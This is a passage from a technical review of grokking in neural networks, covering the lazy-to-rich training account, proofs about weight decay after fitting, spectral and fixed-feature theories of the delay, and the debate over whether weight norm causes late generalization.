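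The late collapse that Prakash and Martin found on handwritten digits is harder to explain by circuit efficiency. Ungrokking requires a smaller dataset and a penalty on the weight norm, and their experiment had neither.

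## The lazy-to-rich explanation

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation that does not rely on weight decay, unlike the weight-norm and circuit-efficiency accounts. In this account, the network first fits its training data using its initial features, which are poorly suited to the task. It generalizes only after it later changes those features.

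### Training with fixed features

While the weights W stay close to their starting values W₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

f(W; x) ≈ f(W₀; x) + ∇f(W₀; x) · (W − W₀)

Here ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Training is *lazy* as long as this approximation holds. The output can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. The numbers in ∇f(W₀; x) act as fixed features of the input, and training only changes how the network combines them. In *rich* training, the weights move far enough to change ∇f, so the network learns new features.

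The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(W₀; x) · ∇f(W₀; x′)

Suppose the output for a training example x′ is too low by e. Under squared error, one small gradient step on this example raises the output for any other input x by ηK(x, x′)e, where η is the learning rate. Training a lazy network on one example therefore changes its output for another only to the extent that the two are similar under the initial kernel.

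Whether training is lazy depends on how far the weights must move. Take a network with L layers whose initial weights have scale α, multiply its output by a constant S, and let the labels have typical size y. Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output, so the output has to move by about y. In a ReLU network without biases, the output's sensitivity to the weights is proportional to Sα^(L−1). The weights then have to move by about y/(Sα^(L−1)), and relative to their starting size this is

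relative change in the weights ∝ y/(Sα^L)

Large initial weights, a large output scale and small labels all make this ratio small, which makes training lazy. Making the network very wide has the same effect under the usual initialization, because the change in the output is spread across so many weights that each one barely moves.

### Three conditions for grokking

Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking can arise when three conditions hold:

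1. The initial features are poorly aligned with the task.
2. There is enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that the test loss follows the training loss from the start.
3. Training starts out lazy.

To define alignment, put the kernel values for all pairs of inputs into a matrix K and the labels into a vector y. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of labels, and a lazy network learns patterns with large eigenvalues fastest. The alignment is

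yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

which is high when the labels consist mostly of these fast patterns.

In one experiment, the researchers varied only the alignment by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels for random inputs. With the first eigenvector as labels, the network generalized immediately. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. More data let networks generalize on harder labels, and enough data eliminated the delay.

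Poor alignment also helps to end the lazy phase. To fit the labels y, the weights of a lazy network have to move a squared distance of about yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix. If y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, this equals |y|²/λ, so the weights have to move ten times as far if the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller. On a badly aligned task, the weights may therefore leave the region where the linear approximation holds before the network has fit the data.

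### Learning a polynomial

The researchers worked out the details on a small regression task. Each input x has D random coordinates with variance 1/D, and the target depends only on the component of x along a hidden direction β:

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

The network has N hidden units with weight vectors w_i and fixed output weights:

f(x) = (S/N) Σ_i φ(w_i · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The constant ε sets the initial alignment. If ε is small, the network starts out much better suited to linear functions than to quadratic ones, but the target is purely quadratic.

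Two averages over the hidden units determine the output. Let w̄ be the average of the w_i, and let M be the average of the matrices w_iw_iᵀ. Then

f(x) = S w̄ · x + (Sε/2) xᵀMx

In a wide network, w̄ starts near zero and M starts near the identity matrix, which favors no direction. Here, learning features means M becomes concentrated along β.

The initial kernel is x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for quadratic functions such as the product of two coordinates. (The paper's main text has ε in place of ε², but its derivation gives ε².) A method with a fixed kernel needs roughly as many examples as the inverse of the eigenvalue, or D²/(2ε²) for this target. It needs so many because a general quadratic function of 100 coordinates has 5,050 coefficients, and the initial kernel does not favor functions that depend on a single direction. A network that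 can change its features has to find only the 100 numbers in β. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected grokking when the number of examples is well above D but well below D².

The average squared error on new inputs splits into three parts:

test error = ¼(|β|²/D − Sε Tr(M)/D)² + |SεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + S²|w̄|²/D

The first part measures whether the quadratic term has the right overall size. (Tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries.) The second measures how far M is from pointing along β. The third measures the linear term, which should be zero because the target has no linear part.

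In a run that grokked, the linear term grew first. This is consistent with the initial kernel, whose eigenvalue for linear functions is D/(2ε²) times the one for quadratic functions. The linear term helped fit the training examples but worsened predictions on new ones, so the test loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, M began to align with β, the linear term shrank, and the test loss fell. With 50 training examples the linear term never went away, with 120 it rose and then fell, and with 500 it stayed small throughout.

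Increasing S lengthened the delay, and a small enough S removed it. Decreasing ε also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss, because a network whose initial features are poorly suited to the task has to learn better ones. Kumar and colleagues do not derive how much data or time a network needs to generalize, even in this model.

### Generalizing while the norm rises

Their main counterexample to the norm-based explanations is a two-layer network that learns addition modulo 23. It has 100 hidden units and trains on 90% of the 529 pairs, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network groks while its weight norm rises. Other moduli between 13 and 31 gave the same result.

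A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. A starting norm below the special norm w_c would not explain the delay either, because *Omnigrok* predicts no delay in that case. However, the delay was short. In one plotted run, the network reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs and generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. In the original division experiment, generalizing took at least 100 times as long as fitting the training data.

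The counterexample is weaker evidence against the circuit-efficiency explanation, which compares weight norms at equal scores. The training loss was still falling between memorization and generalization, so the network's outputs were changing along with its norm.

The norm also rose in the polynomial task, but the setup may make that inevitable. If the initial output is subtracted, a perfect fit requires M to change by ββᵀ/(Sε). This change increases the sum of M's diagonal, which is proportional to the squared weight norm, so any network that solves this version of the task must end with a larger norm than it started with.

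### Changing the output scale

If large initial weights delay generalization by making training lazy, then reducing the output scale should remove the delay without any change to the weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- On MNIST, starting from the enlarged weights that *Omnigrok* used to induce grokking, they shortened the delay continuously by lowering S. It vanished at S = 0.0001.
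- In the teacher-student task, where *Omnigrok* had induced grokking by doubling the student's weights, a smaller S removed the delay and a larger S lengthened it.
- In the one-layer transformer of Nanda's team, the delay disappeared at S = 0.15.

For two-layer networks on the polynomial task, they varied both scales and found that the outcome depended on α²S. Networks with the same α²S had similar relative weight changes and final test losses. This agrees with the estimate above for L = 2. Doubling the initial weights multiplies the output by four, and dividing S by four cancels the increase. For ReLU networks without biases or weight decay, the two changes cancel exactly under gradient descent with small steps, apart from a difference in training speed that adjusting the learning rate can correct.

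This equivalence also limits what the experiments show. Under squared error, a two-layer network whose output has been divided by four needs weights twice as large to produce the same answers. Lowering S therefore raises w_c and makes a fixed initial norm smaller in comparison, so a supporter of the norm theory would also expect the delay to shrink. The experiments do show that whether a given initial norm leads to grokking depends on how the network turns weights into outputs.

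The effect of weight decay doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. With S = 0.5, raising the transformer's weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising S to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes the network out of lazy training. They cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay, which would make the delay inversely proportional to the weight decay. The norm theory predicts the same relation.

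### Laziness in linear networks

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should explain such effects with *layerwise linear models* before turning to nonlinear networks. These models have several layers but no nonlinear units. The simplest multiplies one weight from each layer, a and b, to match a target T. With a suitable choice of units, gradient descent gives

da/dt = −b(ab − T)

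db/dt = −a(ab − T)

Each weight sets the speed at which the other changes. If both start small, they grow slowly at first and then accelerate each other. If a starts much larger than b, a barely changes, nearly all the learning comes from changes in b, and training is close to linear. The difference a² − b² stays constant during training, so training cannot correct the imbalance.

Training can also be lazy when the layers are balanced. Consider p such pairs, with output S Σ a_ib_i, and let half of the products start out positive and half negative so that they cancel. The outcome depends on the ratio

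ρ = S Σ_i (a_i² + b_i²) / (2T)

If every a_i and b_i starts at 1 or −1, training multiplies the positive products by 1/ρ + √(1 + 1/ρ²) and divides the negative ones by the same factor. At ρ = 10 the factor is 1.1, so the network reaches the target while its weights hardly change. At ρ = 0.1 the factor is 20, and the positive products, which have the right sign, come to dominate. Since the sum of squares grows with the square of the initialization scale, ρ is proportional to α²S/T. The solvable model thus includes both the combination that Kumar and colleagues found and the effect of label size.

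Nam and colleagues conclude that grokking is a special case of poor initialization, which a smaller ratio of weights to targets would fix. They also cite experiments by Kunin and colleagues in which larger initial weights in the later layers shifted learning to the earlier ones and shortened a transformer's delay in generalizing on modular arithmetic. But Nam and colleagues' solvable models minimize the average error over all inputs, so they have no separate test set and cannot show late generalization. The models explain what makes training lazy, while the link to grokking comes from the experiments on nonlinear networks.

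### Transformers and adaptive optimizers

The lazy-to-rich explanation is less well supported for AdamW, the optimizer used in most grokking experiments. Kumar and colleagues compared the transformer with its own linear approximation and found that the two diverged quickly, even though the transformer later grokked. They describe the change from lazy to rich training as a "sufficient but not necessary mechanism" and say that the effects of adaptive optimizers remain poorly understood.

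*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that the output scale S is also harder to interpret with these optimizers. Under squared error and plain gradient descent, the output changes at a speed proportional to S², so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by S² to keep the early speed constant across values of S. Adam already divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which largely cancels S. Dividing the learning rate by S² as well makes it 44 times as high at S = 0.15, and under AdamW the weights then also decay 44 times as fast per step. Either change could remove the delay even if laziness had no effect on it.

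When Singh, Misra and Orvieto kept the learning rate at 0.001, the trend reversed, and transformers with a larger S generalized sooner. They attribute this to the effect of S on cross-entropy, since a larger output scale makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. They also found that the features feeding the transformer's last layer changed throughout training. If the original transformer experiment used the rescaled learning rate, as they assume, it provides little evidence about lazy training.

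Chou and colleagues found that representations improved gradually before networks began to generalize, which also counts against a sudden switch from fixed to changing features. This finding is compatible with a milder version of the account, in which features change from the start but too slowly to help at first. Their result for MNIST is harder to accommodate. At each stage of training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last-layer representation. This classifier became less accurate before the late rise in test accuracy, so training was damaging the representation instead of leaving it unchanged. Both the damage and the delay disappeared with standard initial weights and the full training set.

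*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes a study in which Lin tracked the NTK directly. The kernel's main eigenvectors aligned with the waves used for modular arithmetic, in both transformers and simpler networks, and this alignment changed as the networks grokked. The paper points out that such measurements show that features change but do not identify the cause.

### Delays without new features

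A linear model cannot learn features, because its gradient with respect to the weights is the input. If such a model generalizes late, feature learning cannot be the reason.

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found an exact solution for a case of this kind. A linear student learns to match a linear teacher from N random examples with d coordinates each, without weight decay. By chance, the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the student learns slowly in directions with little variation. Errors in those directions hardly affect the training loss, but they affect the loss on new inputs as much as errors in any other direction, because new inputs vary equally in every direction.

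The researchers counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold. With r = d/N below 1, the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²) steps

At η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. Late in training, the test loss is a constant multiple of the training loss, about 380 times as large when r = 0.9. Both losses fall smoothly, and the delay is the extra time the test loss takes to cross the same threshold as the training loss. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artifact of how they defined accuracy. A two-layer tanh network close to the lazy regime behaved nearly the same way.

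In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues report a result that weakens one of the three output-scale experiments. In the teacher-student task, the training and test losses fall together, and whether grokking appears to occur depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. They call this apparent grokking a "mirage" and argue that studies of grokking should track the loss.

The loss can also behave as it does in grokking without the model learning any new features. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. One coordinate of each input reveals its class, and d others contain only noise. For large datasets, the critical ratio of d to the number of training examples is one half. Above this ratio, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training examples, and the classifier never generalizes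 perfectly. Below it, the noise coordinates can't separate them, so the weights on the noise stop growing while the weight on the useful coordinate keeps growing, and accuracy on new examples approaches 100%.

Just below one half, the weights on the noise grow very large before they level off. If the noise is strong, this happens quickly, but the useful weight takes a long time to catch up. The test loss rises and then falls, and the delay can be arbitrarily long. The same pattern appears in the polynomial task, and it requires neither weight decay nor an accuracy threshold.

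In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalization in other models, though under more contrived conditions. Their linear regression had two training points, three irrelevant features and initial weights that strongly favored those features. Test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy between about epochs 20 and 1,000 and had largely caught up by epoch 2,000, but only with weight decay. They also found delays in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. The Gaussian processes are less clear counterexamples to the lazy-to-rich account, because training adjusted the similarity measure, somewhat as rich training changes the NTK.

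Miller and colleagues also added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of neural networks learning arithmetic modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. This fits Kumar and colleagues' first condition, since irrelevant inputs make the initial similarities less informative, but it fits the linear models equally well.

A late fall in test loss is therefore not evidence that a network has changed its features. The polynomial task provides better evidence. Kumar and colleagues calculated the lowest test loss that regression with the initial kernel could achieve, and the network's final loss was well below it, so fixed features could not have produced that result. In other tasks, comparing a network with its linear approximation can distinguish the two kinds of delay. If the linear version generalizes just as late, slow learning along useful directions is enough to explain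 the delay. If the linear version never generalizes but the network does, the network must have learned new features.

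## Proofs about weight decay after the training data are fitted

Once a network fits its training data, almost all further change in its weights comes from weight decay, so the rest of training is simple enough for proofs. In each proof the delay is proportional to 1/(ηγ), but the proofs differ on what changes inside the network during that time.

### From fixed features to a small norm

Lyu and colleagues studied homogeneous networks with L layers. Training starts from αW̄, where α is large and W̄ is a fixed set of weights that give zero output. The weight decay γ is small, and training follows gradient descent in continuous time, with one unit of time equal to 1/η steps.

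The proof separates the size of the weights from their direction:

W(t) = s(t) · (W̄ + D(t)), where s(t) = αe^(−γt)

Here s is the current scale, which falls through decay alone, and D is the change in direction. Since the output at W̄ is zero, homogeneity gives

f(W; x) = s^L f(W̄ + D; x) ≈ s^L ∇f(W̄; x) · D

For the network to produce an output of size y, D must have size about y/s^L. In a two-layer network with y = 1 and s = 10, that is 0.01. The weights can therefore lose most of their norm while hardly changing direction. They move a long way, nearly straight toward zero, whereas in ordinary lazy training they barely move. The features ∇f(W̄; x) stay the same, so the network acts as a fixed-kernel predictor.

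This ends when s falls to about 1, because D is then no longer small. Setting αe^(−γt) = 1 gives

t = (ln α)/γ

For squared error, the theorem holds for any small positive number c. At time (1 − c)(ln α)/γ, the network makes the predictions of the smallest D that fits the training data with the initial features. At some time between (ln α)/γ and (1 + c)(ln α)/γ, its weights come close to meeting the first-order conditions for the smallest-norm weights that fit the data. For classification, the earlier solution maximizes the margin among linear classifiers on the initial features, and the later one maximizes it among all networks of a given norm. These results hold in the limit of large α. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the change takes up a tiny share of the training time, which can make the rise in test accuracy sharp.

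The time (ln α)/γ equals the *Omnigrok* delay if w_c is the norm at α = 1, but the reason for it is different. In *Omnigrok*, the norm has to fall into a range where solutions generalize, whereas in the proof it determines how far the weights must turn to fit the data. There, w_c is the norm at which the weights have to turn a lot, so its definition doesn't depend on test performance. The rescaling objection doesn't apply to the proof, which is about where training goes from a particular starting point. The proof also implies that multiplying the output by S lengthens the early phase by (ln S)/(Lγ), which fits the finding of Kumar and colleagues that a larger output scale lengthens the delay.

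The solution at the theorem's endpoint meets the first-order conditions but may not have the smallest norm, and the general theorem doesn't establish that it predicts new examples well.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with η = 0.002 and γ = 0.0001. It fitted its training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten times as many. The time scale 1/(ηγ) is 5 million steps, which roughly matches the delay. But the run used the standard initialization, so ln α is zero and the formula can't predict its delay. The formula does predict that the jump comes later with larger initial weights or weaker decay, as they found. Without decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

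Their matrix example, which is easier to follow, is to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model is the matrix UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V both start at α times the identity matrix. To first order, entry (i, j) depends only on the weights in positions (i, j) and (j, i), so correcting one entry changes only that entry and its mirror image. The early solution is therefore memorization, with the known entries right and the unknown ones at zero. A small norm favors matrices of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank one because each entry is a row number times a column number.

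With α = 10, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number. Lyu and colleagues also proved that, for low-rank matrices with enough known entries, training eventually recovers the whole matrix with small error, but they did not bound how long this takes.

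### When the later solution is worse

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the later solution is better than the early one. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a "diagonal" network, a linear classifier whose coefficient on input x_k is u_k² − v_k². The smallest weights that produce a given coefficient have v_k = 0 if the coefficient is positive and u_k = 0 if it is negative. In both cases, the sum of the squared weights, u_k² + v_k², equals the coefficient's absolute value. Minimizing the weight norm therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favors classifiers that use few inputs. The early solution instead minimizes the ordinary length of the coefficient vector, which favors classifiers that use many inputs.

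This network groks when few inputs matter. In one experiment, only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the class, and the network had 256 training examples. The theory predicts that, up to constant factors, the early kind of solution needs about 300,000 examples (3 × 100,000) and the late kind about 100 (3² × ln 100,000). The network fitted its training data quickly, failed on new examples, and much later reached 100% test accuracy.

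Lyu and colleagues then changed the task to produce the opposite of grokking, which they call *misgrokking*. They separated two classes by a wide gap along a random direction, so that every input coordinate carried a little information about the class, and trained on 32 examples. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much more training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

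In both experiments, weight decay moves the network toward a smaller norm, but this improves generalization in only one of them. A smaller norm helps only when the particular network can represent the right answer with small weights, as is apparently the case in modular arithmetic. *Omnigrok*'s test-loss curves measure how well small weights suit a given task and network, so they can't support a general law that smaller weights generalize better.

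Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, show that the choice of norm can determine whether a model that fits its training data generalizes. They study linear regression without noise, with far more features than examples and a target that uses few of the features. They construct a family of norms that blend the sum of absolute coefficients with the largest absolute coefficient. As one setting of the norm crosses a critical value, the solution changes from recovering the target exactly to doing no better than a model that always predicts zero, although the training error is zero on both sides. For more common norms, generalization improves more near a perfect fit when the norm favors sparse solutions more strongly and when the target is sparser. They vary the strength and type of the penalty instead of following training over time, so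 their theorems do not give a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

### Moving along the solutions that fit

Large initial weights are not essential to a slow second phase. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that one exists for a broad class of smooth training losses, whatever the architecture or initial scale. As γ goes to zero, training separates into two parts. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a set M of solutions that minimize the training loss. Then, over times of order 1/γ, they move along M in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In the slowed-down time s = γt, this motion is

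dW/ds = −P(W)W

where P(W) keeps only the part of a movement that runs along M.

Musat independently reached nearly the same conclusion for networks trained with squared error, and gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. The training loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so M is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. From (−1, 1), training goes quickly to (0, 2), which fits the example but computes 3 + 1 as 2. The training loss has no effect on the difference w₂ − w₁, which starts at 2 and decays as 2e^(−γt). For independent random inputs with unit variance, the average squared error after the fit is

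½(w₂ − w₁)² = 2e^(−2γt)

This falls by a factor of 100 in 2.3/γ units of time. The weights end up close to (1, 1), which gives correct addition.

Real solution sets are curved, and Musat proves that the same behavior occurs close to them. As the weights approach M, the gradient of the training loss becomes more nearly perpendicular to M. The loss therefore keeps the weights near M but does not move them along it. In small networks learning modular addition, the actual updates agreed best with the norm-reducing direction while the network was generalizing.

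Musat also works out what this does to embeddings when the decoder always adapts fully. The cost of an arrangement is then its own squared norm plus that of the smallest decoder that fits the data. Suppose that two examples have hidden vectors of length 1 whose dot product is ρ. With a separate output for each answer, the smallest decoder's squared norm is

- 2/(1 + ρ) if the examples have the same answer
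- 2/(1 − ρ²) if they have different answers

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the first falls from 2 to 1, while the second rises from 2 to infinity. Reducing the decoder's norm therefore draws together examples with the same answer and keeps examples with different answers apart. The effective loss of Liu and colleagues includes only the attraction, and *Clustering and Alignment* had to assume the repulsion, whereas here both follow from weight decay.

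The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, although the researchers observed the same two phases in one. M must be a smooth surface of minima, and the loss must rise away from it with at least some minimum curvature. The path the weights follow without decay must also stay bounded. This essentially restricts the theorem to regression, because under cross-entropy without decay the weights keep growing after the fit and never settle on a solution.

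Their result also concerns only optimization and does not guarantee that the test loss will fall. It did fall in one of their examples, in which they filled in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with γ = 0.001. They could see why from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. The model first found a matrix with many large singular values. From around t = 100, all but three of them shrank toward zero, and the remaining three approached the true values.

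Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' modular-addition network is a counterexample, although it generalized while its training loss was still falling, a period the theorem treats as part of the fast phase.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

With the weight decay that people normally use, a fitted network keeps a small training error, which goes to zero as the decay does. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* argues that this remaining error causes the network to learn better features.

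The theory starts with a homogeneous network and a loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors. Decay shrinks the weights, which shrinks the outputs, and only an error can produce the gradient that restores them. The two effects balance when some error is left. Let σ be the output minus the target along one eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel, y the target along it, and Λ the eigenvalue, which measures how easily training can change the output in that direction. With the kernel held fixed, the error settles at

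σ = −Lγy/(Λ + Lγ)

For two layers and γ = 0.01, the network misses 1% of the target where Λ = 2 and half of it where Λ = 0.02. It can still classify every training example correctly. Its relative error is largest in the directions that its features represent worst.

If the kernel can change, the error changes it. For a two-layer network and a direction useful for the task, such as one of the waves in modular addition, the theory uses the approximation

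dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2γΛ

where a measures how strongly the error affects the feature. The output is too small, so σ is negative and the first term makes Λ grow, while decay works against it. The error adjusts quickly, so we can substitute its settled value with L = 2:

dΛ/dt = 2γ · (ay/(Λ + 2γ) − Λ)

Everything on the right is multiplied by γ. Weaker decay leaves a smaller error, and a smaller error strengthens the feature more slowly. When γ is much smaller than Λ, the equation has a simple solution in which ay − Λ² decays as e^(−4γt). If the feature has strength Λ₀ after the fast fit and the network generalizes at strength Λ_g, this takes

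n = ln[(ay − Λ₀²)/(ay − Λ_g²)] / (4ηγ) steps

The strength grows smoothly, but a prediction becomes correct only when the right answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. If this happens for many held-out examples at similar values of Λ, accuracy on those examples jumps.

This differs from the simplest version of *Omnigrok*, in which weight decay alone produces generalization. It is closer to the second part of the path *Omnigrok* describes, where the training loss orders the embeddings. It also fits Nanda and colleagues' networks, in which something must have counteracted the decay for thousands of steps.

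The equation for Λ is the weakest step in the argument. It follows one direction at a time and treats a as a positive constant, but homogeneity does not guarantee that a is positive. If a were negative, the leftover error would weaken the useful feature.

### Two grids of trained networks

The same equations predict where generalization should stop as the learning rate and weight decay vary, whereas the 2022 phase diagrams only recorded such boundaries. In the table, Λ_fit is a typical strength for fitting the training data, g is the share of the target that the outputs must reach to count as fitted, and Λ_max is the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

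| Requirement | Predicted condition | How the researchers placed the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Enough training steps | η above a limit proportional to 1/γ when decay is weak | Fit to 53 points on the observed boundary |
| Useful features can grow strong enough | γ < (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g) | Calculation from the same fit |
| The network can fit its training data | γ ≤ Λ_fit(1 − g)/(2g) | Separate fit to the observed boundary |
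| Updates remain stable | η < 2/(Λ_max + 2γ) | Separate fit to the observed boundary |

To test them, the researchers trained 7,560 two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Each trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 pairs. When decay and learning rate were both low, networks only memorized the training pairs. Raising either one led to generalization, but raising them too far made networks lose their fit to the training pairs or never reach it.

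When weight decay was weak, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing was close to the predicted inverse relation. Its slope on logarithmic axes was −1.17, and an exact inverse would give −1. Among networks that generalized, the time to first reach 10% test accuracy also followed 1/(ηγ).

A second grid of 1,890 one-block transformers (42 × 45 settings), each trained for up to 60,000 steps, gave a similar map, although the theorem does not cover transformers because they are not homogeneous. Their memorization boundary was at about ηγ × 60,000 = 1, so a transformer needed roughly one decay time, 1/(ηγ) steps, to generalize within the run. The simpler networks needed 2.6 decay times.

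These grids support the inverse relation better than any other part of the theory. The other curves have the predicted form, but the researchers positioned them using the same data. The limit on feature growth is the only one they did not fit separately, and its value, γ = 0.0007, is also the upper end of the range they used for the underlying fit. In that fit, the predicted times had to be stretched by an extra factor of about 25, and the feature's strength grows by just 0.03% before the network generalizes. The paper treats these numbers as effective values, not measurements. "Grokking" on these maps means only that both accuracies finished above 90%, with no minimum delay, and every network in a grid used the same random seed.

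Two other experiments concern the features themselves. In a network learning addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept getting clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, long after training accuracy had leveled off. The researchers also trained 40 pairs of networks that shared their data and initial weights. One network in each pair had an extra penalty, only for the first 3,000 steps, that pushed its kernel toward that of a trained teacher. With the penalty, the average time to 50% test accuracy fell from 20,200 steps to about 13,500. This is better evidence than the maps are that early features affect the delay, but the teacher's kernel also contains information about the structure of addition that the students would otherwise have had to learn.

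### The same delay with fixed features

*To Grok Grokking* derives a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in ridge regression. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηγ), where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. The model has m fixed features and n training examples, with m much larger than n. Gradient descent quickly fits the part of the weights that affects the training outputs. The rest starts at random values and shrinks only through weight decay, which multiplies it by 1 − ηγ at each step. Until this part has faded, it makes predictions on new inputs inaccurate.

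The proof covers all three stages of grokking: an early fit to the training data, a long period of failure to generalize, and eventual generalization. The paper notes that neither the theorem of Lyu and colleagues nor that of Boursier and colleagues covers all three in general.

The bounds are explicit, so we can calculate them for a case with 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features, starting weights of variance 1, η = 1 and γ = 0.0001. The training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, if we use the standard estimate for the smallest eigenvalue of such data. The test loss takes at least 12,000 steps to fall below 0.01. With γ = 0.00001, the training bound stays the same and the test bound rises to 120,000 steps.

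However, the model has to do very little to generalize in this example. The target weights have length 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a model that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.001, well under the threshold. The model only has to lose its random starting function. In modular addition, by contrast, a network that always gave the same output would be right about once in p attempts. The proof therefore establishes how long weight decay takes to remove a harmful starting function, but a network learning modular addition also has to build a mechanism for addition.

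*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows that, in a model with fixed features, a direction in weight space contributes to the slow improvement only if it affects the outputs for new data but not the training outputs. In Musat's example, w₂ − w₁ is such a direction. If new inputs also always had x₁ = x₂, this direction would not affect their outputs either, and there would be no grokking.

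Kim's formula includes momentum, in which each update carries over a fraction β of the previous one. If the decay enters through the gradient, the component that matters shrinks from size A to size ε in about

n = (1 − β)/(ηγ) · ln(A/ε) steps

With β = 0.9, that is a tenth of the time without momentum. Momentum doesn't speed up decoupled decay, which is applied directly to the weights. Multiplying the component by k leaves every training output unchanged but adds (1 − β)(ln k)/(ηγ) steps to the delay, so networks with identical training behavior can generalize at very different times.

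In a modular addition experiment, Kim found that the delay was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηγ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes, where the theory predicts 1. A theory without feature learning thus predicts the scaling at least as well as the spectral theory does, even though networks are known to learn features on this task. Kim does not claim that features stay fixed during the experiment, and reports that their growth affects the actual numbers. The theory also does not cover grokking without weight decay, the sharp jump in accuracy, or adaptive optimizers such as AdamW.

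The delay law of Truong and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It can be useful in practice because it predicts the remaining delay at the moment of memorization with an average error of 35%. But the condition they give for its linear approximation requires a width far above 2,000, and their transformers have a width of 128. They answer that the norm declined almost perfectly exponentially, as a linear model predicts. Weight decay tends to produce such a decline whether or not the features change, so the decline doesn't establish that the approximation holds.

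A delay proportional to 1/(ηγ) is therefore evidence only that weight decay controls the timing. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* acknowledges that this timing cannot distinguish feature learning from fixed features. For modular addition, the amount of training data needed provides better evidence. As the paper recounts, Mohamadi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a kernel which treats all the input symbols alike, as a network's initial kernel does, can need far more examples than a network that learns features and keeps its norm bounded. If a network generalizes from fewer examples than any such kernel could, it must have changed its features, however long it took. But their proof does not establish that gradient descent finds the small-norm solution, as *To Grok Grokking* notes.

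## Whether the weight norm causes the delay

Weight decay can clearly control when a network generalizes, but that doesn't show that it works by shrinking the weight norm. The claim that the norm explains grokking can mean at least four things:

- The norm has to fall before a network can generalize late.
- A network that has fitted its training data generalizes once it reaches a certain norm, w_c.
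- The norm determines how long generalization takes.
- The norm merely changes at the same time as whatever causes generalization.

One network that groks while its weight norm rises refutes the claim that grokking requires the norm to fall. But it provides little evidence about timing, because the norm could still speed up or slow down grokking without starting it. To test for an effect on timing, experimenters have to change the norm themselves.

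### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues' small network grokked while its weight norm rose, but it had one hidden layer and used squared error. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks with more hidden layers did not generalize in such settings without regularization. They then produced a stronger counterexample, a network with two hidden layers trained with cross-entropy.

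Their explanation starts with rounding. Cross-entropy uses the *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2⁻²³ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct score leads all the others by about 16, the exponentials of the wrong answers are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the correct score. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. With 64-bit arithmetic, the lead has to reach about 36, so collapse comes later.

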